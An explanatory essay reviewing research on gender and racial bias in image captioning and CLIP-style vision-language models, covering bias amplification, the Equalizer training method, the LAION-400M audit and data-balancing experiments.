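A captioning model describes a whole photograph in a sentence, and the person in it may be a small figure snowboarding down a slope or someone seen from behind, bent over a stove. The model writes one word at a time, giving every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the picture and the words it has already written. When it reaches the word for the person, the likely candidates include "man", "woman" and "person". If little of the face or body is visible, the snowboard or the stove can change which word it chooses, much as the room did in the kitchen example.

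Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, tested whether a model guesses gender from the scene by covering first part of each person's body in a photograph, then the whole outline, then a rectangle around it. They ran a captioning model called BLIP on each version and estimated which pixels had contributed to its gender words. The share of those pixels outside the person was 66.8 per cent with nothing covered and 74.8 per cent with the rectangle in place. Even with the rectangle, a quarter of the pixels lay where the person had been, so either such estimates are rough or the size and position of the blank area are cues too.

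In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) hid one object at a time and measured how the total probability of male words in a caption, minus that of female words, changed. They tested 79 objects on ten captioning models, including GPT-4o. A tie was among the 20 objects that shifted this difference most towards male words in nine models, and a toaster in eight. A cake was among the top 20 for female words in seven models, and an umbrella in six. If the rankings were random, one or two of the 79 objects would still make the top 20 in at least six models, so the umbrella result is weaker evidence than the tie result. However, a tie is something a person wears, so it is less clearly part of the scene. The test measures only an association, because hiding an object can shift the probabilities without changing the word in the caption.

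### Bias amplification

A model can also exaggerate the associations in its training data, which researchers call *bias amplification*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in two systems. One named the activity in a photograph and who was doing it, and the other listed the objects and the person's gender. For each activity they calculated a bias score:

bias towards men = photos of men cooking / (photos of men cooking + photos of women cooking)

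Men were 33 per cent of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16 per cent of the cooks in the model's predictions. The share of women therefore rose from 67 to 84 per cent, an amplification of 17 percentage points. (The paper's abstract describes the same change as a disparity that grows from 33 to 68 per cent, meaning the gap between women's share and men's.)

For each activity or object, Zhao and colleagues took the gender with more than half of the training photographs and subtracted its share in training from its share in the predictions. The mean amplification was 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 for objects, rising to 7.2 and 8.1 points respectively when one gender had over 70 per cent of the photographs. Only 46 per cent of activities showed any amplification, compared with 66 per cent of objects.

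The measure compares totals, so it can be zero even when many individual labels are wrong. Suppose 33 of 100 cooks are men, and a model labels all 33 as women and 33 of the women as men. The predicted share of men is still 33 per cent, so amplification is zero, but 66 people have the wrong label. A difference between the totals does show that some labels are wrong. If the model labels only 16 of the 100 cooks as men, it must have mislabelled at least 17 of the 33 men, or just over half.

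Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not change the trained model. Their algorithm labels a batch of photographs and compares the share of men in each activity with the share in the training data. If the two differ by more than 5 percentage points, it lowers the scores of the overpredicted gender and labels the batch again, for up to 100 rounds. This cut average amplification by 40.5 per cent for activities and 47.5 per cent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, however, the share of men rose only from 16 to 20 per cent. The method also needs the whole batch before it can finalise any label, and it relies on the new photographs having the same mix of men and women as the training photographs. If half the cooks in the new photographs were men, it would still adjust the labels towards the training share of one third.

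### Covering the person during training

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, tried to change which evidence the model uses. Ordinary caption training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the next word of a human-written caption. Their system, Equalizer, adds two penalties.

The first applies when the person is hidden. The researchers take a training photograph whose caption contains "man" or "woman" and fill the person's outline with the picture's average colour. They then run the model up to the point where the gender word belongs and compute:

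penalty when hidden = | probability of "woman" − probability of "man" |

If the model gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.1 because the picture contains a snowboard, the penalty is 0.6. If it gives both words 0.2, or both 0.5, the penalty is zero. This term therefore pushes the model towards equal probabilities for the two genders, but doesn't itself favour "person".

The second penalty applies to the original photograph, with the person visible. For a caption that says "woman", it is:

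penalty when visible = probability of "man" / probability of "woman"

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person" give a penalty of 0.4, and so do 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93. The penalty depends only on the ratio of "man" to "woman", so the model can put most of its probability on "person" without raising it. The ordinary caption penalty still pushes the model towards the word the human used. Training minimises the sum of all three penalties, with the hidden-person penalty multiplied by ten.

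The test photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with five human captions each, and showed roughly three men for every woman. Overall gender error fell from 12.8 to 7.0 per cent. On a second set with 500 men and 500 women, it fell from 19.3 to 8.1 per cent. Neutral words did not count as errors. The results for the first set, split by gender, show where the improvement came from:

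| Training method | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 75.9% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

Among women, wrong labels fell by 21 points, with about half replaced by right labels and half by neutral ones. But among men, right labels fell by 16 points, and nearly all of these became neutral. Balancing the number of men and women in training had almost no effect, probably because individual scenes stayed unbalanced.

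The gains also varied by scene. Error fell from 27.7 to 18.1 per cent in photographs with kitchens and from 30.3 to 17.6 per cent in those with umbrellas. It rose slightly, from 7.3 to 8.1 per cent, in those with snowboards, the example in the paper's title. When the researchers covered the people in the test photographs, Equalizer still produced roughly two captions describing men for every one describing women, although the other versions they tested did worse.

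The mask covers the whole person, clothes included, so the training treats a dress or a haircut as proper evidence of gender. The model could still mislabel a woman with short hair for the same reasons face classifiers do, even if the snowboard doesn't influence it. The reference labels come from captions, and Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender was not visible, so some of the model's errors are disagreements with an annotator's guess.

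*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) introduced a measure of amplification that distinguishes between a model writing "woman" because the picture contains an umbrella and writing "umbrella" because it contains a woman. The 2017 measure also skips any activity that has equal numbers of men and women in the training data, and *DPA* (2024) aims to cover those activities.

Nair and colleagues adapted the idea to whole captions. Their score compares how strongly gender and objects are linked in a model's captions and in human ones. Eight of the ten COCO-trained models they tested amplified the influence of objects on gender. On a scale from −100 to 100, Equalizer scored 25.5 and its base model 27.4, which means the link was about 1.7 and 1.8 times as strong, respectively, as in human captions. That's a much smaller improvement than the fall in error suggests. Both findings can be true, because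 the error rate counts wrong words about individuals, while the score measures a pattern across thousands of captions. On the influence of gender on objects, the base model did better than human captions, but Equalizer lost most of that advantage.

### Faceless workers and forced guesses

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about pictures as well as caption them, and many have been trained to avoid biased answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, May 2026) tested four open models on pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. An image generator made about 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a person discarded any with visible gender markers.

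When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked the four models to describe what the person was doing, three almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80 per cent of the delivery drivers and 57 per cent of the cleaners male. They then asked each model to guess "male or female" in one word. The table shows the share of "male" answers for eight of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
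|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The figures have no gender, so none of these answers is a wrong label. The test measures which gender the models default to when the gender is ambiguous, and they mostly choose "male". Their defaults don't follow employment statistics. All four models called pilots female more often than they called hairdressers female, although women are 7 per cent of American pilots and 92 per cent of hairdressers.

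That oddity suggests that something in the pictures besides the job affects the guess. The generator may have drawn hairdressers with slightly male-looking builds or clothes that the human check missed. The question also put "male" before "female", which may favour the first option. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs and got similar results, but they covered only construction workers and nurses, used ten photographs for each condition, and included some doctors among the nurses.

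They also took the models' internal numbers for each patch of a picture, found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female words, and scored the mix from fully male to fully female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers, but that lean fell sharply towards the last layers. For firefighters, the score leaned male throughout. The model could therefore associate the florist with women internally and still answer "male".

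This internal score is also an association, but the researchers tested whether it affects answers. At one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, they removed the component of the internal numbers that separates female from male words, and the share of nurses the model called female fell from 65 to 30 per cent. Adding a female component for three other occupations raised the share of "female" answers from about 22 to 100 per cent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The middle-layer signal therefore influences the guess, though the experiments don't show where the later layers lose this signal. The loss is milder but still present in a version of Qwen2-VL that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so that training can't be its only cause.

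Clothing colour alone shifted the lean towards one gender. A pink hat roughly halved the male lean for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses compared with blue scrubs.

### Photographs of people at work

Tests on photographs of visible people can measure wrong labels. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, published in September 2026, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia examined the common practice of putting a few captioned example pictures into the prompt to show a model what kind of answer to give. They tested six open models with up to eight examples, drawn only from pictures of men, only from pictures of women, or from both.

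When the models captioned COCO photographs of single people without being given examples, their error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points in every model. The gaps were far larger when the researchers gave the models photographs from 23 occupations and an unfinished phrase such as "the doctor and", then compared the probabilities of "his" and "her". In photographs of one person, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5's was 13.0 points higher for men. The test had only 69 people of each gender, so MiniCPM's gap amounts to 19 people.

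Models guessed a gender more often after seeing examples of it. Eight pictures of women reversed MiniCPM's gap to 27.2 points against men. In photographs of two people, Qwen-VL got the gender of 85.5 per cent of women wrong after eight examples of men, and 9.7 per cent after eight examples of women. In captioning, the same switch reduced Phi-3.5's error rate for women by much less, from 2.25 to 0.79 per cent. This is probably because a model can write "person" in a caption, which Xiang and colleagues counted as correct, while the pronoun test compares only "his" and "her". Choosing examples that resembled the new photograph did not help, because the pool contained more men than women and so did the selection.

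In another 2026 test, *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues showed models a photo of a worker and asked whether it contained a worker of the opposite gender in the same occupation. On one collection of 500 samples, the average probability of a "yes" was 0.40 for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, 0.11 for its larger version and 0.62 for MiniCPM-V. This probability also measures wrong gender labels, but some of the "yes" answers may come from a general tendency to agree, and some may be right because the collection includes photos of several people.

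Neither study separates people whose gender is unusual in their job from the rest, and an average can completely hide the errors made about them. In a set of ten male and ten female nurses and ten male and ten female plumbers, a model that always writes "her" for nurses and "his" for plumbers mislabels all ten male nurses and all ten female plumbers. Its average error rate is still the same for men and women.

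Other work measures associations without having a model label anyone's gender. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's numerical representations of 220 face photographs with those of 150 phrases about jobs and activities. The comparison shows which phrases are closer to women's faces.

### When a caption should say "person"

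When a photograph gives little evidence of gender, a model can write "person" instead of guessing. In *See or Guess* (2024), an ordinary captioning model often wrote "man" or "boy" for whatever was in the masked part of a picture, while a model trained on masked pictures described what was visible, such as a child's bicycle or a horse.

Equalizer's results give a rough price for caution. Among 100 women and 100 men, it would make about 21 fewer wrong guesses than the ordinary model and 5 fewer right ones, which looks like a bargain. In the original test set, where men outnumber women, it avoids about 6 wrong labels per 100 people and gives up about 8 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong word is than a missing one. Suppose a right gender word is worth 1 point, a neutral word 0, and a wrong one costs c points. With probability p of being right, the gender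 word is the better choice only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a wrong word does as much harm as a right one does good, and 90 per cent if a wrong word does nine times as much harm.

The scene can make a model confident about gender, as it did in the kitchen example, so a confidence threshold is not enough. A better test is whether the person's appearance provides the evidence for the gender word. Equalizer's training hides the person for this purpose, and a developer could run the same check on a finished model by covering the person, captioning the picture again, and using "person" if the model still gives the gender word with similar confidence.

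How much usefulness a caption loses by saying "person" depends on the reader. Captioning models describe pictures to visually impaired people, who may want to know that a woman is waving at them. Blind readers often can't notice and correct a wrong "man" as sighted readers can, so they benefit more from the right word but are also harmed more by the wrong one. Someone searching a photo library for women snowboarding will miss every picture captioned "a person on a snowboard". Equalizer's score on a standard measure of similarity to human captions fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3, perhaps partly because it wrote "person" where people had written "man" or "woman". But when a photograph counted as showing a man or a woman only if at least three of the five annotators mentioned gender, Equalizer used neutral words largely where people did, and it matched the human choice among "man", "woman"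 and neutral better than the other versions.

Neutral wording changes only the caption. The models that described faceless florists neutrally still answered "male" when they had to choose, and an image search that uses a model's internal numbers doesn't use the caption. Xiang and colleagues found a remedy that works partly through neutral wording. When they replaced the real example photographs in a prompt with generated ones, most models mentioned gender less often. Among captions that did mention gender, the gap between men and women still shrank in most cases, but by less than one percentage point.

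Developers also need to check whom a model describes with a neutral word. If it writes "man" for every man and "person" for every woman, a test that counts neutral words as correct will report no errors, even though a search for women would return no results.

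## From web images to model behaviour: the LAION-400M audit

Captioning models and gender classifiers learn their cues from training images, but outsiders can seldom inspect those images. OpenAI has not released the images it used to train CLIP, but several open CLIP models were trained on LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million web images with their captions. In an audit published in October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in the LAION-400M images and compared the label counts with the behaviour of models trained on that dataset or on similar data.

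### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M stores the web addresses of pictures rather than the pictures themselves, so fewer can be downloaded as websites change. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that still had about 376 million pictures. An object detector drew a box around each person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels stopped agreeing with human ones below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. One person checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5 per cent of them. In 10 per cent the detector had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5 per cent it had missed someone.

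To label gender, three vision-language models each sorted 3 million boxes into "male", "female", "mixed" (people of both genders in one box) and "unclear". The researchers shuffled the answer options because models can favour one letter in a multiple-choice question. They then picked 100,000 boxes, almost all of which the three models had labelled the same way, trained a smaller classifier on most of them, and used it to label the whole collection. The classifier was 97.2 per cent accurate on boxes held back from training, but this figure is inflated because the held-back boxes were also ones on which models had agreed. On two outside collections with human labels, it was 95 and 90 per cent accurate.

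Race required an extra step because some groups appear in few pictures. The researchers searched the captions for country names and related terms, took a million boxes for each of seven groups, and kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5 per cent of the boxes found with terms for Black people and 2.7 per cent of those found with terms for Latinos. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the few people whom all three models labelled Latino, which is close to learning a stereotype.

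Two people checked the labels on 648 pictures and agreed only moderately on race. They disagreed especially often about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, so the audit's figures for people perceived as Middle Eastern are among its least certain.

### Who appears, and next to which words

Of the boxes, 42 per cent show men, 35 per cent show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. About 28 per cent show people perceived as White, four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half have no clear race label.

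Girrbach and colleagues write that the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default. It probably contributes, but the ratio of men to women, 42 to 35, is only 1.2 to 1, far weaker than the 4 to 1 in the kitchen example. A ratio that small can decide a guess when a picture contains no other evidence, but almost any cue would outweigh it.

The size of the male surplus also depends on who or what labels the faces. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined 79,902 faces from LAION-400M's much larger successor. One classifier, FairFace, labelled 57 to 61 per cent of them male, while another, DeepFace, labelled more than 70 per cent male. DeepFace may well be overcounting men here, since it mistook most of the "unhappy" generated women for men in the 2026 retest. In both tools' labels, the women in the collection were younger than the men, and angry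 faces were linked with men. The link with anger can't be only DeepFace's mistake, since it also appears with FairFace, which did much better in that retest.

Girrbach and colleagues compiled 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest", by extending a list from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). Among pictures whose captions contain these words, men's share was 57 per cent higher than in the whole collection, Black people's was 51 per cent higher, and that of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206 per cent higher, or about triple. White people's share was 22 per cent lower.

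These are relative changes, and the groups differ greatly in size. If 2 per cent of the people with a race label are Middle Eastern, a rise of 206 per cent raises their share to about 6 per cent. White people make up more than half of those with a label, so they are probably still the largest group in pictures with crime captions, even after a fall of 22 per cent.

A caption can contain a crime word without the person in the picture being a criminal. The list of crime words includes "warrant", "prosecution" and "acquittal", and a caption about an arrest may accompany a picture of the police officer. The researchers also did not compare the captions with crime statistics, so the figures can't show whether the web exaggerates any group's part in crime. They do measure the material from which a model learns, and CLIP's training does not distinguish between the officer and the suspect.

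Among captions that were not neutral, 33 per cent of those with men were negative, compared with 21 per cent of those with women and 40 per cent of those with people perceived as Middle Eastern. But a hate speech detector gave higher scores to captions with women than to those with men, often because of pornographic content.

### Web pictures compared with the census

A model that closely follows its training data could still be wrong about the world if the data are wrong. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues compared the top 100 Google Images results for each of 685 occupations with US employment figures for 2019. Three people judged the gender of each face. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the occupations averaged 0.08 in the employment figures and 0.15 in the images, equivalent to 54 and 57.5 per cent men.

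A difference of 3.5 points is small, but an average across jobs can hide larger distortions that cancel out, such as too many men among programmers and too many women among nurses. In a wider set of 2,986 social categories, including "neighbour" and "friend", Guilbeault and colleagues found stronger gender associations in pictures than in news text, for both male-typed and female-typed categories. They had to rescale the text measure to make that comparison, so the census result, which compares two headcounts, is easier to interpret.

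These pictures came from Google's ranked results, while LAION-400M's were collected differently, so the 3.5-point figure may not apply to that dataset. The direction of the result is still a reason not to treat web pictures as a neutral record. Web pictures affect people as well as models. In an experiment with 423 Americans, participants who looked up occupations in Google Images showed stronger gender associations afterwards than those who looked up text.

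### How CLIP turns captions into similarities

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for captions, and each turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers. The *cosine similarity* of two lists measures how far they point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

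Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions. For each picture, it computes the similarity s to every caption in the batch and applies this penalty:

penalty = −log [ exp(s_own / τ) / (exp(s_1 / τ) + exp(s_2 / τ) + … + exp(s_N / τ)) ]

Here s_own is the similarity to the picture's own caption, N is the number of captions in the batch, and τ, also learned in training, sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability CLIP gives the right caption. A second penalty is calculated the same way, but compares each caption with all the pictures in the batch.

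Suppose most pictures with "arrest" in the caption show men. Training then moves the numbers for "arrest" towards whatever those pictures share, such as handcuffs and police cars, but also beards and men's clothes. This puts "arrest" a little closer to pictures of men, even men who have nothing to do with the police.

A small difference in similarity can produce a confident label. CLIP typically multiplies the similarities between a picture and the candidate captions by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. If a face has a similarity of 0.26 to one caption and 0.24 to another, the difference becomes 2, the odds become e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the first caption gets a probability of 88 per cent.

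### A bias score for each word

To find out which gender CLIP associates with a word, Girrbach and colleagues compared the word with a set of women's pictures and a set of men's pictures:

bias score = (mean similarity to women's pictures − mean similarity to men's pictures) / standard deviation of all the similarities

The score adapts a test that researchers first used on lists of numbers representing only words. For example, the word "nurse" might have similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23 to pictures of three women, and 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21 to pictures of three men. The means are 0.25 and 0.23, so the difference is 0.02. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all six values, about 0.019, gives a score of about 1.04. A positive score means that the word is closer to the pictures of women, and a negative score means that it is closer to those of men. Dividing by the standard deviation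 makes scores comparable between words whose similarities are spread out differently.

One of the men in this example is closer to "nurse" than one of the women is. The score describes two averages and doesn't show how CLIP would label any of the six people.

For each word, the researchers took all captions in the data that contain it, kept those whose pictures show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. They then had two numbers for each word, one from the data and one from the model. Their main word list had 2,261 social categories from the Google Images study that appear in at least 100 captions.

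### What "60 to 70 per cent" means

Plot each word as a dot, with the share of women in the data along the bottom and CLIP's bias score up the side, and draw the best straight line through the dots. R-squared measures how well the line fits:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

R² is 1 if the line passes through every dot and 0 if knowing the share of women doesn't help to predict the score at all. Girrbach and colleagues got 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two outside collections. Twelve CLIP models gave similar results. For two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the score was the share of women among 100 generated pictures of, say, "a sailor". R² was 0.64 and 0.63.

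These values are the source of the audit's best-known claim, that simple co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias in the models. The percentage is the share of the variation in scores between words, such as "sailor" and "nurse", that co-occurrence in the data predicts. With an R² of 0.64, the line's typical error is still 60 per cent as large as the error from guessing the average score for every word (the square root of 1 − 0.64 is 0.6).

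R² measures how closely the dots fit a line, not how biased a model is overall. If every bias score doubled, the line would be steeper but R² would stay the same. It would also stay the same if every word moved towards men by the same amount. An R² of 60 to 70 per cent therefore does not mean that this share of a model's wrong guesses comes from the data, or that balanced data would remove that much bias.

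Both kinds of change seem to occur to some degree. Words that appear equally often with men and women in the captions tend to be more strongly associated with men in CLIP. Stable Diffusion still produces mostly pictures of men for many categories with mostly women in the data, and Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the generator pushes moderate shares towards the extremes. However, fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so curvature explains little of the variation that the line leaves unexplained.

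### How far the regression can be trusted

Nobody changed the data and retrained a model to see whether the scores changed. A CLIP model trained from scratch can only get its associations from its training pairs and the training method, so the data must matter, but the regression doesn't establish which feature of the data is responsible. The model may link "nurse" with women directly, because nurse captions accompany pictures of women. The link may also be indirect, if nurse captions mention wards and children and other captions with those words accompany pictures of women. The two kinds of link will usually occur together, so a regression that includes only the direct one attributes the effect of both to it. Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect links the most promising thing to model next.

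Some of the fit is probably trivial, because the list of social categories includes words such as "uncle" that refer to one gender by definition. Any competent model will place these words at the correct end of the line, so including them raises R² without providing any evidence about stereotypes.

The labels could also inflate the apparent transfer from data to model, because the labelling classifier sometimes relied on clothing. If it labels a half-hidden figure in a dress as a woman, and CLIP also associates dresses with women, their shared association would look like transfer. This can't be the main explanation, because R² was at least 0.57 with test pictures from outside collections. The problem is harder to dismiss for Stable Diffusion, because one of the three models that produced the training labels also labelled the generated pictures. Stable Diffusion was also trained on parts of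 LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, and the CLIP text encoder that converts its prompts into numbers may add associations from other data.

The choice of test pictures affects the score as well. According to *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), hiding a tenth of the objects in test pictures or slightly blurring the backgrounds can change the measured bias of CLIP models by up to 43 per cent, even though the people stay the same. A score for "nurse" may partly reflect whether men or women appear more often in front of white walls in the test pictures.

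The fit is also much worse for crime words, which cause the most concern. Nearly all of the 59 crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but the data hardly predicted which ones leaned most in CLIP. The sample is small, and the words sit so close to one end of the scale that there is little variation to predict. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions with each word accompany pictures of people who are not White. The audit therefore shows that crime words appear unusually often with Black and Middle Eastern people in the data, but it does not show that models learn the association from that data.

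### From similarity to a wrong label

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which OpenAI had its own model, CLIP, classify 10,000 face portraits from the FairFace collection. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human labels, such as "animal" and "gorilla". CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5 per cent of the men and 9.8 per cent of the women. A cropped portrait cannot justify a crime label, so each one counts as an error about a person.

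The gap between men and women matches the captions in LAION-400M. The pattern for race does not.

| Perceived group | Change in share of pictures with crime captions, LAION-400M | Faces given a crime label by OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 19.7% |
| Black | +51% | 16.4% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 4.4% |
| Latino | +19% | 10.8% |
| South Asian | +13% | 24.4% |
| White | −22% | 24.9% |
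| East Asian | −22% | 1.3% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about zero. White people have one of the lowest figures in the data and the highest rate of crime labels. Girrbach and colleagues cite OpenAI's test as agreeing with their counts, but it doesn't agree on race. OpenAI trained its CLIP model on a different, private collection, which may explain part of the mismatch.

The list of possible labels may explain more. It also included labels such as "Black man" and "white man". Web captions seldom mention that someone is White, so "white man" may be a weak match even for a White man, and a crime label can then score highest without being a strong match. Black faces had the highest rate of non-human labels, 14.4 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for White faces.

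Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the choice of labels matters. When they added "child" to the list, the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5 to 14.7 per cent. The model's associations were the same in both tests, so a developer can halve or double such errors for one group by changing only the list of labels.

Simple gender errors also fail to match the make-up of the data. *DataComp* (2023) compares ways of filtering web data for training. One of its best CLIP models identified gender correctly in 91.7 per cent of FairFace portraits, but labelled between 17 and 21 per cent of Black, Southeast Asian and East Asian men as women. The surplus of men in web data would suggest that women are more likely to be labelled as men. But in a clear portrait the model relies on facial cues, which may fit these men badly because its training data included fewer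 of them.

### Whether larger datasets made matters worse

LAION-400M has a successor with about 2 billion English image-text pairs, and CLIP models of the same designs have been trained on each dataset. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 of these models on portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression. For each portrait, the models chose between "human being" and the seven crime and non-human labels from OpenAI's test.

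In the larger models, the probability of "criminal" rose with the larger dataset, by 65 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20 and 47 per cent respectively. Non-human labels became less common. The result for the larger models is based on two late snapshots of one training run on the small dataset and one model trained on the large dataset, so another run might give a different number.

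An earlier study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), found that the share of Black women whose top label was "criminal" rose from 21.2 to 41.3 per cent with the larger dataset. The test is odd, though. The rate for "human being" was only 18.6 per cent with the smaller dataset and 9.4 per cent with the larger, so most people of every kind got an insulting label, perhaps because hardly anyone captions a photograph "a photo of a human being". A picture of an expressionless person facing the camera in a plain T-shirt also looks rather like a police photograph, and a model with more data may have learned that resemblance better. That could explain a general rise in "criminal" labels, but not by itself why the rise would be larger for some groups.

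Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, measured relative gaps between groups. If a model labels 12 per cent of one group criminal and 8 per cent of another, the gap is 0.5, because the first rate is 50 per cent higher. They report that going from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased bias, but their table shows mixed results. It allows 24 comparisons between the two datasets, covering two model sizes, two picture collections, and gender and race gaps on three kinds of label. The gap rose in 14 and fell in 10. The most consistent increase was again in larger models' use of crime labels, where the average gap between races rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on one collection and from 2.18 to 4.64 on the other. These models gave crime labels to only 3 to 8 per cent of faces, and ratios between such small shares are unstable.

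The same study compares OpenAI's private data with LAION-400M at equal size. According to its abstract, LAION produces smaller gender gaps and larger racial gaps, but the table shows the reverse for the larger model and portraits. There, the gender gap on crime labels is 0.23 for OpenAI's data and 2.18 for LAION's, while the racial gap is 5.28 for OpenAI's and 2.76 for LAION's. Either way, two collections of the same size produced very different models, which supports Al Sahili and colleagues' main conclusion that the source of the data matters more than the amount.

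Models trained on more data may also learn subtler stereotypes. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler versions of the snap judgements people make from faces. Adding languages does not remove bias either. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages. All four, including SigLIP-2, whose developers had taken steps against bias, had a stronger gender skew than English-only counterparts.

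On this evidence, increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs did not improve the models. It probably did harm for crime labels in larger models, but it did not reliably make models worse.

### What balancing the data achieved

The audit did not test how changing the co-occurrences and retraining would affect a model. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind with more than 150 models, most of them trained on a billion image-text pairs from Google's own web collection. They distinguished *representation bias*, a surplus of one group overall, such as more men than women, from *association bias*, a link between a group and something else, such as more men among the pilots.

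Their algorithm gives each training pair a weight and adjusts the weights until men and women are equally common and gender no longer correlates with occupation. It then keeps or drops each pair according to its weight, and it dropped about 10 per cent. In some runs it also removed correlations between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases, which the researchers call proxies, because a model can learn associations indirectly. For example, a cockpit looks like machinery, so if machinery appears mostly with men elsewhere in the data, the model can still associate pilots with men even when half the pilots are women.

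Balancing reduced representation bias. On pictures with no particular evidence of gender, the models gave "man" and "woman" more nearly equal probabilities, and removing the proxies' correlations helped further. The order of training mattered a great deal, as a model that saw balanced data only in the last 10 per cent of training lost most of its general preference for one label over the other. A developer can therefore repair this problem late in training and with little computation.

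Association bias was harder to reduce. It fell gradually as the model trained longer on balanced data, whether early or late in training. The proxies made it worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

In a larger run, with 10 billion examples and SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, the researchers showed the model images of one random man and one random woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. For each occupation, they recorded the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, and they reported the largest difference.

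| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A difference of 38.8 points means that the model picked one gender about 69 times in 100. After balancing, it still did so 65 times, so removing the measured correlations from the data reduced the bias only modestly. This reduction can't be compared directly with the audit's 60 to 70 per cent, because it describes the worst occupation, while the audit's figure describes the spread across thousands of words. This run also included the proxies, which had hurt in smaller runs, and automatic labels miss some of the people they should balance. Still, the result suggests that direct co-occurrence predicts much more of the bias than removing that co-occurrence eliminates, as one would expect if indirect links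 carry part of the bias.

Balancing the data did not measurably change how well the models told men from women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues checked this to make sure they had not simply made the models unable to recognise gender, and were satisfied to find no significant difference. The result is disappointing for people whom the models misgender, because weakening the associations between gender and occupation did not noticeably reduce the number of wrong labels.

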